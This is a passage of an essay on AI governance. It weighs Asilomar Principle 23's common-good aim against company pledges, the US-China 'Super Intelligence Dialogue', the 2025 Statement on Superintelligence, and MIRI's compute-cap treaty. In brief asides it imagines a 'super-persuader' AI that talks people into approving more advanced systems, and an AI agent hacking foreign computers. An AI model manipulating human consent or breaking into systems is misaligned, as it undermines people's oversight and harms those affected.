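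None of these companies claims to be building superintelligence for a single organisation. Altman has written that it should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. Mark Zuckerberg promises a "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and contrasts it with a central system that would do all valuable work while people lived on handouts from its output. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other goals against profit. Trustees with no financial stake in the company choose some of its board.

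The companies have a serious economic argument on their side. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, American innovators captured only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Customers got most of the rest through better and cheaper products. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, a company could pursue profit and still deliver nearly all the benefit to other people, without a charter or a windfall clause.

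But the pattern depends on competitors who copy an invention and push its price down. A company whose system could out-invent every rival might never face such competitors. The pattern also depends on customers having money, and many people would have little if AI took over most paid work. The Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) quotes a warning that early access to better decision-making tools could turn "the rich into super-rich" and help dictators stay in power. Selling access to everyone does not deal with that problem if the seller keeps a much more powerful version for itself.

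If good intentions are enough to comply with Principle 23, all these companies may comply, and the principle gives nobody a reason to prefer one over another. A better test is what each company has given up. Unlike a mission statement, a binding cap on profits or a duty to help a rival would require a large sacrifice from the company that won the race to superintelligence.

### The United States and China

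Under Principle 23, superintelligence should not be developed for the benefit of "one state", but both leading AI powers treat AI as a contest between states. President Trump has told American companies not to slow down, so that the country can stay ahead of China. Even so, he and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* describes a White House fact sheet that announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about incidents.

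The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The new name makes Principle 23 harder to apply, because Trump uses it for AI in general, including systems far less capable than those Bostrom or the drafters had in mind.

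China's language is closer to the principle. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue a path to "global AI for good and for all" and repeated China's view that the United Nations should have a central role. This is easy to say, particularly for the country that is slightly behind and would gain from sharing.

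In practice, the US and China are planning something more modest, a channel for sharing information about AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example of such an incident is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Experts told VOA they did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. One of them, the former American official Chris McGuire, thought the summit might already have achieved about as much as the relationship allows.

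In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That would help prevent accidents that harm both countries. The agreement does not commit either government to share the gains from superintelligence or to refrain from using it against the other. Rivals have often cooperated to avoid a shared disaster while still trying to win, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear hotline.

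Judging by this record, early norms have influenced what companies and governments say, and in OpenAI's case some of what they do, but they have not stopped the race. A member of the *Superintelligence 28* reading group predicted that everyone would support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage. So far, leaders have kept endorsing the principle in public while competing, but no one has yet held the kind of power that would fully test it.

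### From permission to prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a much stricter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably. The statement had gathered 71,390 signatures by late 2026, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

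The signatories were politically far more varied than the participants at Asilomar. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and several religious leaders. Prince Harry also signed, and Bloomberg named him first in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, were not among the announced signatories.

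Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the call for a prohibition, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition could end, but it would apply immediately, and anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would have to wait until the conditions were met.

Bess (2020) took a similar position earlier in *Plan B for Strong AI*, arguing that people should not build superintelligent machines unless someone can show that the machines are reliably stable and obedient. Neither Bess's condition nor the 2025 Statement has the same scope as Principle 23, as three hypothetical projects show.

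| Project | Principle 23, read as a rule about aims | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A company sincerely wants to help everyone but cannot yet control its system | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Scientists agree that a system is safe and the public supports it, but the company intends to keep nearly all the gains | Forbidden | Permitted |
| An international project would share its gains and scientists consider it safe, but most of the public opposes it | Permitted | Forbidden |

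The middle row shows that the Statement is not simply a stricter version of Principle 23. The Statement has no rule about who benefits, although the public might refuse to support a system that enriched only its owners. A forum post called *The perpetual technological cage* connects the two concerns. It suggests that some risk might be acceptable if superintelligence were to benefit all humanity, but objects that at present everyone would share the risk while most of the benefits would go to a few.

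The requirement of public support partly addresses Blue and Hogan's criticism by giving people outside the industry a veto. The organisers also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This does not follow, because the other 95% may include people who want light regulation or have no opinion. The poll also covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity.

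Neither condition specifies how much agreement is enough. Public support might also become a poor safeguard as AI improves. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If such a system existed, people's consent would no longer show that a decision was in their interests, and a company could use an advanced system to win approval for a more advanced one.

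### How governments might enforce a halt

The Statement does not explain how to enforce a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a detailed plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition, because a halt by one country would only let others catch up. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

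The plan would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret project with 16 of them would need four years to reach the upper limit.

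Better algorithms would steadily undermine this arrangement. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The plan therefore also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and possibly stronger measures to stop their projects.

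Unlike the Statement, the plan would stop development well below superintelligence, before AI could automate AI research, because a system that can invent better algorithms might make hardware limits useless. The paper judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay could change that. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for accelerating research, so the plan may already need the more intrusive controls on running models that its designers hoped to avoid.

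### Objections to a prohibition

The most immediate objection is that governments will not agree. Schneider told Conn in 2017 that global bans are hard to enforce, and Bess acknowledged that the power superintelligence could bring would tempt people to abandon restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that the political will does not exist and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as confidence-building and transparency. The September dialogue could become one of these steps, though the two governments have not presented it that way. A few weeks' pause in training at OpenAI or Anthropic, or a voluntary accord at the White House, is a much weaker measure than allowing the two governments to inspect each other's data centres.

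Critics also fear that a state able to track every large collection of chips and question AI researchers could abuse those powers. The paper argues that superintelligence is the greater danger to liberty, since it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and controllable, but if it is neither, the surveillance would reduce liberty for little benefit. The plan would also give the first two seats on its governing council to the United States and China, which fits poorly with a principle about all humanity, even if no agreement could work without them.

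The hardest objection to a long halt is that people would die during it whom superintelligence might have saved. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might make it possible to stop ageing, which gives people who value their own survival a reason to want it soon. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths as soon as it arrived, but had a 10% chance of killing everybody. The expected loss would be 800 million lives, or about 13 years of deaths at the current rate. Someone who counted only people alive today should then accept a delay of up to about 13 years if it removed the whole risk, but not the decades that the halt might last.

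The acceptable delay depends on the assumptions. At a 50% risk, which is closer to what the paper's supporters fear, it rises to about 67 years. If medicine improved quickly without superintelligence, fewer people would die in the meantime and a longer halt would be easier to justify. Anyone who gives full weight to future generations would accept almost any delay that reliably reduced the risk of extinction. But even a short halt would do harm if it merely handed the lead to a secret project with weaker safeguards.
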